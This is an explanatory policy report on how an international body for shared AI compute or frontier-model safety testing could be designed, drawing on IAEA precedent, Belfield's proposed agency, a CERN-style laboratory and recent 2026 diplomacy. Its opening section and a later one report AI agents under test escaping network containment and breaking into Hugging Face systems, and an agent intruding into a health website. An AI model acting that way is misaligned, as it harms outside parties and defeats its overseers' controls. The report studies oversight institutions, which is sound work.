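# A single coordinating body for shared AI compute or safety evaluation: how it could be designed and where interests diverge

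## What a single coordinating body would control

A coordinating body is an organisation to which several independent parties hand one shared task. Civil aviation has one for safety standards, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), and nuclear energy has one for inspections, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). AI has no comparable body, although Maas and Villalobos counted forty-nine proposals for new international bodies in their literature review *International AI Institutions* (2023). Such a body could run safety tests on the most capable AI models or manage the computing power needed to build and study them.

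"Compute" means the chips, data centres and machine time that developers use to train and run AI models. A safety evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its developer's safeguards work. For example, an evaluator might measure whether a model can break into a computer network or how often it lies to its users. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far, but there is no agreed threshold, and whoever sets one decides whom the body can bind. When the Australian government announced in November 2026 that it would legislate for frontier AI, it referred to "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability". The law firm Piper Alderman pointed out in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) that the announcement contained no thresholds for which companies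 or models that covers. Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues noted in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) that the previous year's frontier models were already outdated and widely available.

The question became pressing in 2026. In July OpenAI was testing internally how well several of its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. The AI agents in the test (programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step human direction) got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform is widely used by AI developers. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, reported that the agents took full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July, and that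 OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on the 19th. Because a safety evaluation harmed an outside company, it is hard to treat testing as each developer's private business. In September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. His plan included outside evaluators with permanent access and common safety standards among the leading laboratories, according to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Nine days later twenty-two political leaders signed the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which raised the idea of a new international institution.

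### Machine time and test results

Compute that one member uses is unavailable to the others. If several members jointly own 10,000 chips, the pool holds 7.2 million chip-hours over a thirty-day month. If one member uses 5 million of them to train a model, 2.2 million remain for everyone else. The body can set rules for who goes short, but those rules can't eliminate the shortage. Chip-hours also can't be stored, so if the body keeps chips idle for a member who might need them next week, those hours are lost.

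Unlike compute, a test result can be shared without leaving anyone with less of it. Once an evaluator has found that a model can get around a common security measure, sharing that finding with twenty governments costs about as much as sharing it with one. Some findings can't circulate freely, however, because a detailed account of how a model defeated its safeguards is also a set of instructions. Tests are also hard to fund because parties that don't pay benefit as much as those that do, which tempts each to leave the bill to someone else. Ho and colleagues expect safety work to be underfunded by default for this reason.

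The evaluator also needs access to things the developer guards. Ho and colleagues write that someone with access to a model might copy its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), clone it by collecting its outputs, or learn enough about its architecture and training process to build another. How much the developer must reveal depends on the test. Researchers can develop evaluations and attack a model to find its weak points through the same interface that paying customers use. Research into a model's internal workings requires the weights and architecture, though perhaps not those of the newest and most sensitive model.

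A compute pool therefore needs a rule for dividing the resource among its members, who will disagree about their shares. An evaluator needs access, secrecy and some reason for outsiders to believe its reports, and disputes about it will concern trust. The two functions are linked because a body that allocates compute can withhold it from a member that refuses testing. Ho and colleagues mention computing resources among the benefits that a regime could reserve for participants.

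### The tasks

A coordinating body could hold any of five tasks, and they differ in how much each asks of the members.

Setting standards means writing down what developers must test for and which results count as a failure. This requires little confidential information, but it is slow, particularly when many countries have a say. Ho and colleagues suggest that a smaller group of states with frontier developers or relevant expertise may at first need to handle urgent risks. The most important choice in setting standards is who participates and how they vote.

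Testing means running the evaluations. An evaluator needs access to information first, then money for skilled staff and its own compute.

Verification means checking, without relying only on a party's word, that it has done what it promised. Unlike testing, which examines a model, verification examines conduct, such as whether a data centre is carrying out a training run that its owner promised not to do. The least intrusive method is for a state to report on itself, and the most intrusive is for inspectors to visit large data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys the international proposals and finds that they all depend on technology that is not yet good enough: meters on the chips, cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules, hardware that enforces limits, and checks that do not expose private data. If that is right, a body that took on verification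 today would have to rely on documents and inspectors much more than its designers would like.

To allocate machine time, the body needs the rule described above and a policy for members that contribute less than they promised or leave with work unfinished.

The case for a single centre is perhaps most straightforward for the last task, collecting incident reports. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites the UN's scientific panel on AI as observing that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern. Pooling reports might reveal patterns that separate collections would miss. But a company that reports its own accident gives its regulator, its rivals and the press information they could use against it. According to Piper Alderman, an Australian government review of an OpenAI agent's intrusion into a health website recommended that the government explore protections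 for those who report incidents and near misses. Without such protections, the most careful companies will report the most incidents and so look the most dangerous.

### The four models of Ho and colleagues

In an early systematic map of this work, Ho and colleagues identified eight functions and grouped them into four model institutions. Four of the functions concern research and the spread of technology: safety research, building consensus about risks and opportunities, developing frontier AI, and giving people access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips.

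| Model | What it would do | Older bodies it resembles | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert consensus on risks and opportunities | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Political pressure; little settled science to draw on |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards and help states apply them; possibly monitor compliance and control inputs | ICAO, the IAEA, the Financial Action Task Force (money laundering) | Getting states to join; keeping up with the technology; deciding which systems to cover |
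| Frontier AI Collaborative | Acquire or develop frontier AI and distribute access to it | Gavi (vaccines), the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Spreading dangerous abilities along with useful ones; poor infrastructure in the countries it serves |
| AI Safety Project | Carry out safety research with its own compute and with access to developers' models | CERN (particle physics), ITER (nuclear fusion) | Getting that access; drawing researchers away from the developers |

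Standards and verification clearly belong to the Governance Organization on this map. Most testing does too, because Ho and colleagues count audits, evaluations and licences as part of monitoring compliance, although the Safety Project would invent many of the tests. A shared pool of compute fits the Safety Project best, with the Collaborative as the alternative if members want products as well as research. The Safety Project would use compute, while the Governance Organization would restrict it. A body that tried to do both would have to tell some members that they may not build what it helps others to build. Incident reporting is not among the eight functions, which is a real gap after the events of 2026.

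Ho and colleagues don't claim their grouping is the best. They think the Commission and the Safety Project would pair naturally, and that a Collaborative could grow into a Safety Project. Maas and Villalobos leave open whether AI needs a body with a double mandate like the IAEA's. The obvious worry about combining functions further is that an institution that develops frontier AI and also sets the safety standards would be judging its own work.

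### The design choices

A list of the body's tasks does not settle who decides, who pays and what happens to a member that disobeys. Two recent drafts contain specific proposals on some of these questions. *Who Can Say No?* includes a term sheet for a small independent body that would judge AI laboratories' answers about who controls them. This body would not test models or set standards, but designing it involves the same choices as designing one that did. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty under which states would limit AI development and the use of chips.

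**Membership.** A club of like-minded countries can decide quickly, but Ho and colleagues warn that it may find it harder to enlist countries that had no part in writing the rules. *Who Can Say No?* allocates seats by field instead of nationality, with one each for AI safety research, public health or a similar field, institutional investment, law or supervision, and a sector that uses AI.

Maas and Villalobos describe the choice of voting rule as one between consensus and a simple majority. Under the draft treaty, the technical body can make decisions rapidly, but any single member of the Executive Council can veto them.

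**Funding.** Under the term sheet in *Who Can Say No?*, participating laboratories and investors pay a levy into a common account administered at arm's length. They must commit two years of funding before the body publishes its first judgement, presumably so that a laboratory that dislikes a judgement can't respond by cutting the budget, at least until the two years run out.

**Access to information.** Members can admit inspectors or look for ways to prove compliance without them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) favours a body that certifies compliance through checks on the chips themselves and sends auditors only when someone contests the result. This would ease worries about sovereignty, but it relies on hardware that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds is missing.

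**Sanctions.** The mildest sanction is publicity. The body in *Who Can Say No?* could not stop a laboratory from going ahead without an answer, only make it visible that it had. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes assessing each country's compliance continuously and tying violations to its international reputation, and cites the World Trade Organization's trade policy reviews as a precedent. Both depend on the offender caring what others think. Ho and colleagues describe a stronger sanction, in which states refuse to import AI from countries the body has not certified, much as they close their airspace to flights from places without ICAO certification. This would hurt a small exporter far more than a country with a huge home market.

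**Exit and change of mandate.** *Who Can Say No?* proposes a body that would dissolve after two years if no laboratory or fund had taken part, which would prevent an empty institution from persisting. Members can also leave a body that continues to exist. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the international network of government AI testing institutes as increasingly nominal since the United States withdrew from joint testing. It also reports that the British institute's mandate changed twice in fifteen months, moving from AI safety broadly to national security and dropping bias and discrimination. A member that had joined for those two subjects would have ended up in a body that no longer covered them.

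### The problem of delegation

All of these choices are difficult because each member would prefer a body that binds the others but exempts that member. Members join because they want the others constrained, and they accept some restraint on themselves in exchange. A common rule can't exempt every member and still bind the others.

Let $s$ be the body's strength, meaning how deeply it may inspect its members and how severely it may punish them. A member gains $B(s)$ from the others' restraint and loses $C(s)$ from its own. It wants $s$ to rise until a further increase would add as much to $C$ as to $B$. A developer or state that is ahead usually has a lot to lose from restraint and less to gain from slowing rivals who are already behind, so its preferred $s$ is low. If decisions require unanimity, $s$ can't rise above what the most reluctant member accepts. A majority vote could raise it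 further, but that member may then leave. This sketch leaves out fear, and a leader that expects a rival to overtake it, or to cause an accident that hurts everyone, may want quite a strong body.

The veto in the draft treaty is an example of this problem. It assures each council member that the technical body will never bind it against its will, but it gives every other member the same assurance. Inspections raise the problem again, because stronger inspections ease states' fear that others will cheat in secret but increase their fear that inspectors will take their own secrets. Ho and colleagues note that both fears may lead states to refuse to join an arms-control style of agreement.

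A centre without binding power avoids the quarrel, but developers can refuse to cooperate with it. Testing by the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's evaluator, is voluntary, and Fladgate reports that Anthropic decided in September 2026 not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model for testing before release. That same month, Anthropic's head called for permanent outside evaluators. The two aren't strictly inconsistent, since a company can welcome evaluators and still decline a particular one.

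In late 2026, these tasks are split among many organizations. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes a layered arrangement in which the UN offers a place to coordinate, standards bodies write technical requirements, governments make and enforce the law, and independent evaluators check compliance, though the division of responsibilities is still unsettled. There are five main positions on what should come next. The leaders who signed the September call want states to explore an international authority that can set standards and enable verification. Advocates of jointly owned compute want members to pool money and chips in a common facility, as European physicists did at CERN, so that those who could not afford frontier research alone can share in it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body without government oversight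 and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Others would put one national agency at the centre, most likely the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests frontier models for the American government. Still others want several bodies with no centre. The most extreme of this group is Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), and whose company would leave each developer responsible for the safety of its own products.

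## The case for an international authority over standards and testing

The main argument for an international authority is that a government can't protect its citizens from models built in other countries. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, applies this argument both to people who misuse powerful AI and to autonomous systems that escape human control. In a small example of the problem, Australia's government could review an OpenAI agent's intrusion into a health website only after it happened, and OpenAI had made the earlier decisions about how to test and contain the agent.

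A second argument is that one country's strict rules do not affect developers elsewhere. CeSIA's *International Governance*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, makes this point about the United States, which has no monopoly on AI development. Suppose twenty states each host a developer. A strict testing rule costs the state that adopts it 5 units in lost investment and reduces expected damage to each of the twenty, including the adopter, by 1 unit. A state acting alone would pay 5 to gain 1, so it does not adopt the rule. If all twenty adopt it, each pays 5 and gains 20. In general, if there are $n$ states and each adoption costs the adopter $c$ and benefits every state by $b$, no state would adopt the rule alone but all would gain from a common rule whenever $b < c < nb$.

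Each state would still do best if the other nineteen complied and it secretly did not, because it would gain 19 without giving anything up, instead of a net 15. Advocates therefore want inspection as well as standards. These figures also hold only if governments roughly agree on $b$. A government that puts the damage at 0.2 expects to gain 4 by giving up 5, so it will stay out even if everyone else joins. Such disagreement exists. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, attributes the recent security incidents mainly to engineering failures, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

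Most countries have no frontier AI developer and little leverage to get access to other countries' models for testing. Even Britain depends on access that another government can cut off. CNA reported in October 2026 that the Trump administration had just lifted a block on American laboratories giving UK AISI early access to their models. If Washington could shut out one of the best-known government evaluators, a testing office in Kenya or Latvia would have little chance of getting access on its own. An international evaluator would have more governments behind it, but it too would need Washington's consent to test American models before release.

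### The September 2026 call

On 21 September 2026 Alexander Stubb, the President of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the Prime Minister of Norway, launched the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland makes three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
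2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The launch text has twenty-two signatories: Finland's president and prime minister, the President of the European Commission, and leaders or foreign ministers from nineteen other countries (Norway, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, the Netherlands, Ireland, Spain, Moldova, Türkiye, Australia, Canada, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya and South Africa). They represent twenty countries, the same number given in the Finnish-language announcement, *Presidentti Stubb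 ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave twenty-one countries plus the Commission, perhaps because Finland has two signatures.

The signatories left most of the design open. As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* points out, the statement is not binding, creates no agency or testing regime, and doesn't specify the thresholds. Its first request calls for "mandatory" testing but is addressed to companies and names no legislature or regulator, so the only party requiring the tests would be the company that has to do them. The statement also doesn't define a qualified evaluator or sufficient access, and "enable verification" could mean sending inspectors into data centres or just giving states a common form to fill in. Støre seems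 to have had something stronger in mind, since he compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, argued that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. Cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports his view that the EU and the American government could already act by enforcing European legislation and existing laws against computer attacks, backed by the threat of prison sentences or fines in the billions. This is a good objection to waiting for a treaty but a weaker objection to having one, because a country with neither a large market nor jurisdiction over the developers can't make the same threat.

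Around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for something narrower in October. According to CNA, they want a body that sets containment standards for models with advanced hacking abilities and keeps a registry of significant security incidents, which should eventually become public. They also want developers to begin by physically isolating frontier models from outside networks. A body with this mandate could start work before defining every dangerous capability. A few days earlier, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said the bloc's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

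Nine governments and nine companies signed the next diplomatic text, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), in Paris on 9 November. It went further than the previous text on testing but less far on creating an institution. The parties commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publishing the non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and to a public repository that could hold test methods and results. They intend to use existing networks of evaluators, including NAAIMES, to make results comparable. Developers also commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, even during training. But national authorities are to establish or recognise the standards, and the signatories promise only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

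Companies will also support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that currently chooses its own evaluators could probably sign that without changing anything. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that CeSIA complained the text lacked enforcement power. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* likewise found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

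### Belfield's International AI Agency

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, supplies much of the detail that the diplomats left out. He begins with national law. A government would first require companies to give notice of any training run above $10^{26}$ operations (single arithmetic steps), five times his figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. In time, companies would have to submit a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, as builders of nuclear power plants do, and the regulator might have to approve the run before it began. Companies would also have to protect the model against theft, and data centres would report how customers used their chips. Before the model's release, the regulator could demand more tests or safeguards.

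The threshold is based on compute because regulators often discover what a model can do only after someone has trained it. Belfield accepts that regulating capabilities directly would be better if it were possible.

Belfield's International AI Agency would sit above these national systems and have three tasks. It would write safeguard standards, so that regulators in different countries asked for the same evidence. It would monitor whether states and companies met them, eventually by inspection. It would also promote research and share access to frontier AI, which could include helping members with skills and computing infrastructure. The third task is modelled on the IAEA's "dual mandate" to spread the benefits of atomic energy while preventing its military use. It gives countries without frontier developers a reason to join a body that would otherwise only supervise other countries' companies.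 He thinks the companies would benefit too, since they would rather meet one set of requirements than a dozen slightly different ones.

He expects the agency to grow in five phases:

1. National AI safety institutes evaluate a new generation of frontier models and so gather evidence about how dangerous they are.
2. The institutes share data and methods through their international network. If they agree on the best way to test for a given danger and their governments then adopt it, they have in effect written a standard.
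3. Governments use AI summits to agree on risk thresholds, preferably with a permanent secretariat that follows up between meetings.
4. Monitoring begins with simple checks, such as whether a company has published the safety policy it promised and kept to it. Remote checks on chips might follow.
5. Inspectors visit the largest data centres, perhaps only to examine randomly chosen chips for tampering.

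Belfield treats the last phase as a distant goal because states and companies have resisted inspections before. Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control agreements during the Cold War, and in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention to protect its trade secrets. The second phase has also gone less smoothly than he hoped, because the United States withdrew from the network's joint testing.

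States would accept all this in return for access to chips. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. The agreement is modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts nuclear exports to states without IAEA safeguards. Belfield argues that the threat would work because chips go out of date within a few years, so a state couldn't avoid a ban by stockpiling them. He also notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, all in the United States or allied countries, whereas each type of equipment on the nuclear export lists has between six and fifty-nine manufacturers.

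Belfield acknowledges that this design shares a problem with the NPT. Countries that buy many chips but lack a suitable regulatory regime, such as Saudi Arabia, might resent a rule written by the countries that make the chips. He also thinks the agency would most likely consist of American allies and leave out China, partly because of fears of espionage. Leaving China out would make agreement easier, but the argument from cross-border risk applies equally to Chinese and American models, and the agency could do little about Chinese models without China as a member.

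The design also assumes that better models will keep needing more compute. Belfield acknowledges that the threshold and the export ban would both be much less effective if developers found ways to train frontier models with far fewer chips, or to spread a training run across many small sites.

### A treaty with a power to pause

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and puts forward a new treaty. This treaty also has a compute threshold, above which developers would face audits of their models, information security and internal governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could halt development if it found the risks unacceptable. The treaty is "conditional" because nobody would have to stop until the network made that finding, whereas the draft treaty on superintelligence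 described earlier would limit development from the start.

This arrangement would take less work to set up than Belfield's agency, since several of the institutes already exist, but their responsibilities would grow considerably. An institute that now tests by invitation would become part of a body that can stop a project worth billions, and it might have to rule on a company from its own country. Much would also depend on how the institutes interpreted "unacceptable". The voting rule matters at least as much as the quality of the audits, because a government could agree to the treaty expecting the condition never to be met, then find itself in a minority when the other institutes decided that it had been.

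### The World AI Cooperation Organization and the UN bodies

China has meanwhile founded an organisation with a different purpose, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* notes that none of them belonged to the G7 or the EU. Thirty-eight countries have now signed, and China was the first to ratify, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*.

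WAICO has held a first summit in Beijing, but its legal status is a little unclear. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November 2026 as both the date the agreement enters into force and the date Russia's decree accepting it took effect, so the first date may be a mix-up with the second.

The founding agreement's aims include promoting safe, ethical and trustworthy AI and widening access to the technology, according to Tatar-inform's *Кабмин РФ принял соглашение о создании всемирной организации по ИИ*. But the practical work that Клерк.ру describes is nearly all cooperation: exchanging technology and experience, aligning national strategies, running joint research and education projects, and bringing AI into industry and medicine. None of it involves testing frontier models or inspecting data centres. In Belfield's terms, WAICO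 has taken on the third task but so far not the first two.

Many of its members probably prefer it that way. At the summit, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*, an Iranian official called for all countries to have fair and affordable access to computing power and models, and warned against technological restrictions. President Xi has also criticised restrictions on chip exports. Belfield's agency would depend on such restrictions, so the two designs conflict even though both promise to share the benefits of AI. The two don't yet compete over testing, and Kazakhstan has backed both WAICO and the September call.

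The United Nations General Assembly set up two AI bodies in August 2025, neither of which can carry out inspections. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts who assess evidence about the technology's opportunities and risks. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a recurring meeting where governments and others discuss policy. According to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, the panel released its first thematic brief on the day the September call came out, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, encouraged experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to engage with it.

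The panel could still help an authority. A common criticism of the IAEA analogy is that states broadly agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 but don't agree about AI. Belfield answers that evaluations will produce the missing evidence, and an international panel could help governments accept results from laboratories other than their own. But the panel couldn't obtain those results if the developer refused access.

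### How the IAEA works

Støre, Belfield and many others use the IAEA as their template. The agency began work in 1957, after the more ambitious Baruch Plan for international ownership of dangerous nuclear activities had failed. All members sit in its General Conference, but a thirty-five-seat Board of Governors makes most of the important decisions. The outgoing Board designates thirteen members, chiefly from the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the other twenty-two. Leading nuclear states can therefore usually count on a seat, but they have no veto on the Board. The Board can find a state in breach of its obligations and report it to the UN Security Council, where five states have a veto.

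Each state's safeguards agreement with the agency sets what inspectors may access. The first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The NPT of 1968 required states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, and the agency produced a standard agreement for this purpose in the early 1970s. Under this agreement, a state declares its material and facilities, keeps accounts, and admits inspectors, who check the accounts against what is physically there.

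Iraq exposed the weakness of this arrangement. It had a safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly visited declared material at its Tuwaitha research centre. Meanwhile, Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme in other buildings on the same site and at undeclared sites elsewhere. Inspectors uncovered its scale only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave them far broader powers. The declared material had largely been in order, so checking the declarations more carefully would not have been enough.

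The Board responded in 1992 by reaffirming that the agency could request special inspections at undeclared locations and by requiring states to submit designs for new facilities earlier. In 1997 it approved the Model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts the protocol must also declare activities such as uranium mining, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with twenty-four hours' notice, or as little as two hours' for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They can also wipe surfaces for traces of enriched uranium. But the protocol binds only the states that accept it, and some with large nuclear programmes have not brought it into force.

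The agency has since been better at detection than at enforcement. In 1992 its analysis of North Korean samples suggested the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared. The agency asked for a special inspection, North Korea refused, and the Board referred the matter to the Security Council. North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006. Belfield says most assessments nevertheless consider the agency remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards and monitoring compliance. That judgment seems fair for the great majority of states, which have accepted inspection and not built weapons.

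The template's comprehensive safeguards apply only to states without nuclear weapons, which makes it a poor fit for AI in a way its advocates tend to overlook. The five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers admit inspectors only to facilities they choose to offer. An AI authority built the same way would inspect countries such as Norway and Kenya thoroughly, but the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, would choose which facilities to open to inspectors.

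### What an AI inspector could count

Nuclear inspectors have a great advantage in being able to weigh things. For a given period they calculate the "material unaccounted for":

$$\text{MUF} = (\text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments}) - \text{closing stock}$$

Nuclear inspectors know what they are measuring, even when they can't measure it precisely. If a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 100 kg, it should have 520 kg. If inspectors find 508 kg, 12 kg are missing. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly the amount with which a state might make a bomb, so somebody has to explain the gap. This accounting is less conclusive at a very large plant. A plant that processes 8,000 kg a year with a measurement error of 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kg, ten times the IAEA's figure, so inspectors there also rely on cameras, seals and continuous monitoring.

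An evaluator has no comparable scale for what a model can do. Breaking into a test network shows that a model has that ability, but failing to break in is much weaker evidence that it lacks it. Suppose a model fails in all of 300 independent attempts. The usual statistical bound, about $3/n$ for $n$ attempts at 95% confidence, still allows a true success rate of 1%, or 10,000 successes in a million attempts under the same conditions. The bound also applies only to the conditions tested. Someone with better tools, cleverer instructions or more patience might get the same model to succeed often.

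Copying is another difficulty, and perhaps a worse one. Inventory records can reveal a theft of plutonium because less of it remains, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. An inspector could therefore find every declared model where it should be while a full copy ran in another country.

Belfield argues, against critics who call AI intangible, that training it is very physical. He projects that by 2030 the largest training run could need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power. Inspectors could count chips, check serial numbers and perhaps confirm locations remotely. A signal covers about 200 km of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a cryptographic challenge within two milliseconds can't be much more than 200 km of cable away. The argument is strong, but much of the hardware needed for trustworthy remote checks is still missing.

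An inspector can count chips to estimate how much training could have taken place, but the amount of training is only a rough guide to how dangerous a system is. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that first took $10^{26}$ operations would take $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ two years later, and the training run would no longer meet the reporting threshold. Belfield expects regulators to raise the threshold over time so that it catches only a few systems, which would leave more such runs unreported. They could lower it instead, but the agency would then have to supervise many more developers.

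A census of chips would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face either, because the failure was in how OpenAI contained and monitored its agents. An inspector looking for that kind of failure would have to examine test set-ups, network controls and logs, and talk to the staff who ran them. The IAEA also interviews scientists and reads records, but it can usually check what it learns against a measured quantity of nuclear material.

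## The case for jointly owned compute

Joint owners of a data centre would already know much of what an outside inspector has to find out, because they would have to agree when a training run starts, how long it lasts, how much compute it uses and which data goes into it. Belfield thinks they could share some of these details with a rival state to reassure it, without giving away the model.

Advocates of joint ownership usually start with cost. *Building CERN for AI*, a proposal from a Brussels think tank called the Centre for Future Generations, says that in early 2025 the EU capped compute spending at €400 million for each of its "AI factories" (public computing centres for researchers and start-ups). That would buy and connect about 5,000 of Nvidia's best chips, while companies such as OpenAI were building clusters of more than 100,000. Twenty countries with €400 million each could build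 twenty centres too small for frontier work, or one cluster of 100,000 chips. If they divided its time equally, each would have the whole cluster for about eighteen days a year.

Safety researchers would also gain machines that no developer controls. A researcher who studies a company's model through its customer interface can lose access if the company dislikes the results. On a public cluster, researchers could train their own models, change one thing, train them again and examine every stage. They would still need a company's permission to study its models.

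A third argument is that joint owners would have less reason to race. Suppose two companies compete for a market worth 100, and each can finish its safety tests or skip them to release sooner. If both make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one skips, it takes 90. Each company that skips causes expected damage of 10 to itself and 10 to the other. A company that finishes its tests therefore gets 50 if the other does too, but 0 if the other skips. A company that skips gets 80 if the other finishes and 30 if the other skips too. Each is better off skipping whatever the other does, so both end up with 30 instead of 50. If they owned one model together, neither could take market share from the other by skipping the tests, so they would finish them. But this works only if no serious competitor remains outside the joint project, since its owners would otherwise have the same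 reason to skip.

### Three versions of the facility

People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for facilities with quite different aims. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes a facility that would provide computing time for any large AI project from others that would train frontier models, work on public goods such as medical research, or study how to control AI.

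The Centre for Future Generations proposes a research laboratory that other developers could work with or compete against. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that a single organisation build the most capable models while the rest of the world stops building them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do nearly all economically useful mental work as well as people can. Belfield proposes a project led by the United States with its allies and the main AI companies.

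| | Open laboratory | MAGIC | Allied project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Research on trustworthy general-purpose AI, with applications and hardware | Develop advanced AI safely under a global ban on rival projects | Train frontier models, possibly up to AGI |
| Members | EU and EEA states, the UK, Switzerland and Canada; others with partial rights | All states that accept the ban | The US, allied democracies, and AI and chip companies |
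| Cost | €30–35 billion over the first three years | Member states pay collectively | Possibly hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Results | Open release at first; licences or hosted access for riskier models | Vetted scientific results and later profits, for all members | Greatest access for the US; hosted access or licensed copies for others |
| Security | Two tiers, with in-house teams for sensitive work | No internet connection, separated research teams, strict vetting | Clusters in the US under American security agencies |

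### A laboratory open to members

*A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) traces the call for a CERN for AI to the American researcher Gary Marcus. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, later took it up. The Centre for Future Generations designed an institution based on the idea, with a staff structure, a budget and a legal form.

The think tank's proposed laboratory would fund researchers in universities and companies across Europe and run its own teams for work that is sensitive or needs long collaboration. Programme directors would have three months to refine and defend a plan, then considerable freedom for five to seven years. The think tank would accept failure in nine programmes out of ten if the tenth mattered enough. At least a quarter of spending on compute and staff would go to fundamental research, such as understanding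 a model's internal workings, because quick commercial projects might otherwise absorb the money.

Political representatives of the member countries would make up the governing board. The think tank argues that governments would otherwise exert influence behind the scenes. The board would decide strategy and leave daily management to the laboratory's leaders, since a country with power over individual programmes might favour its own industry. Major changes might need a supermajority of all full members and a supermajority of the founders. Full members could use the most sensitive models, while partial members would be limited to less sensitive work. The board could suspend or expel a member that passed on technology without permission.

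The original estimate of €30–35 billion, from *CERN for AI* by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, includes about €25 billion for data centres. At the price implied by the AI factory limit, that would buy roughly 310,000 chips, which last only about four years on average. If chips accounted for most of the €25 billion, replacing them would cost around €6 billion a year. The laboratory could cover some of this by licensing models and renting out spare machines, but member states would have to pay for much of it indefinitely.

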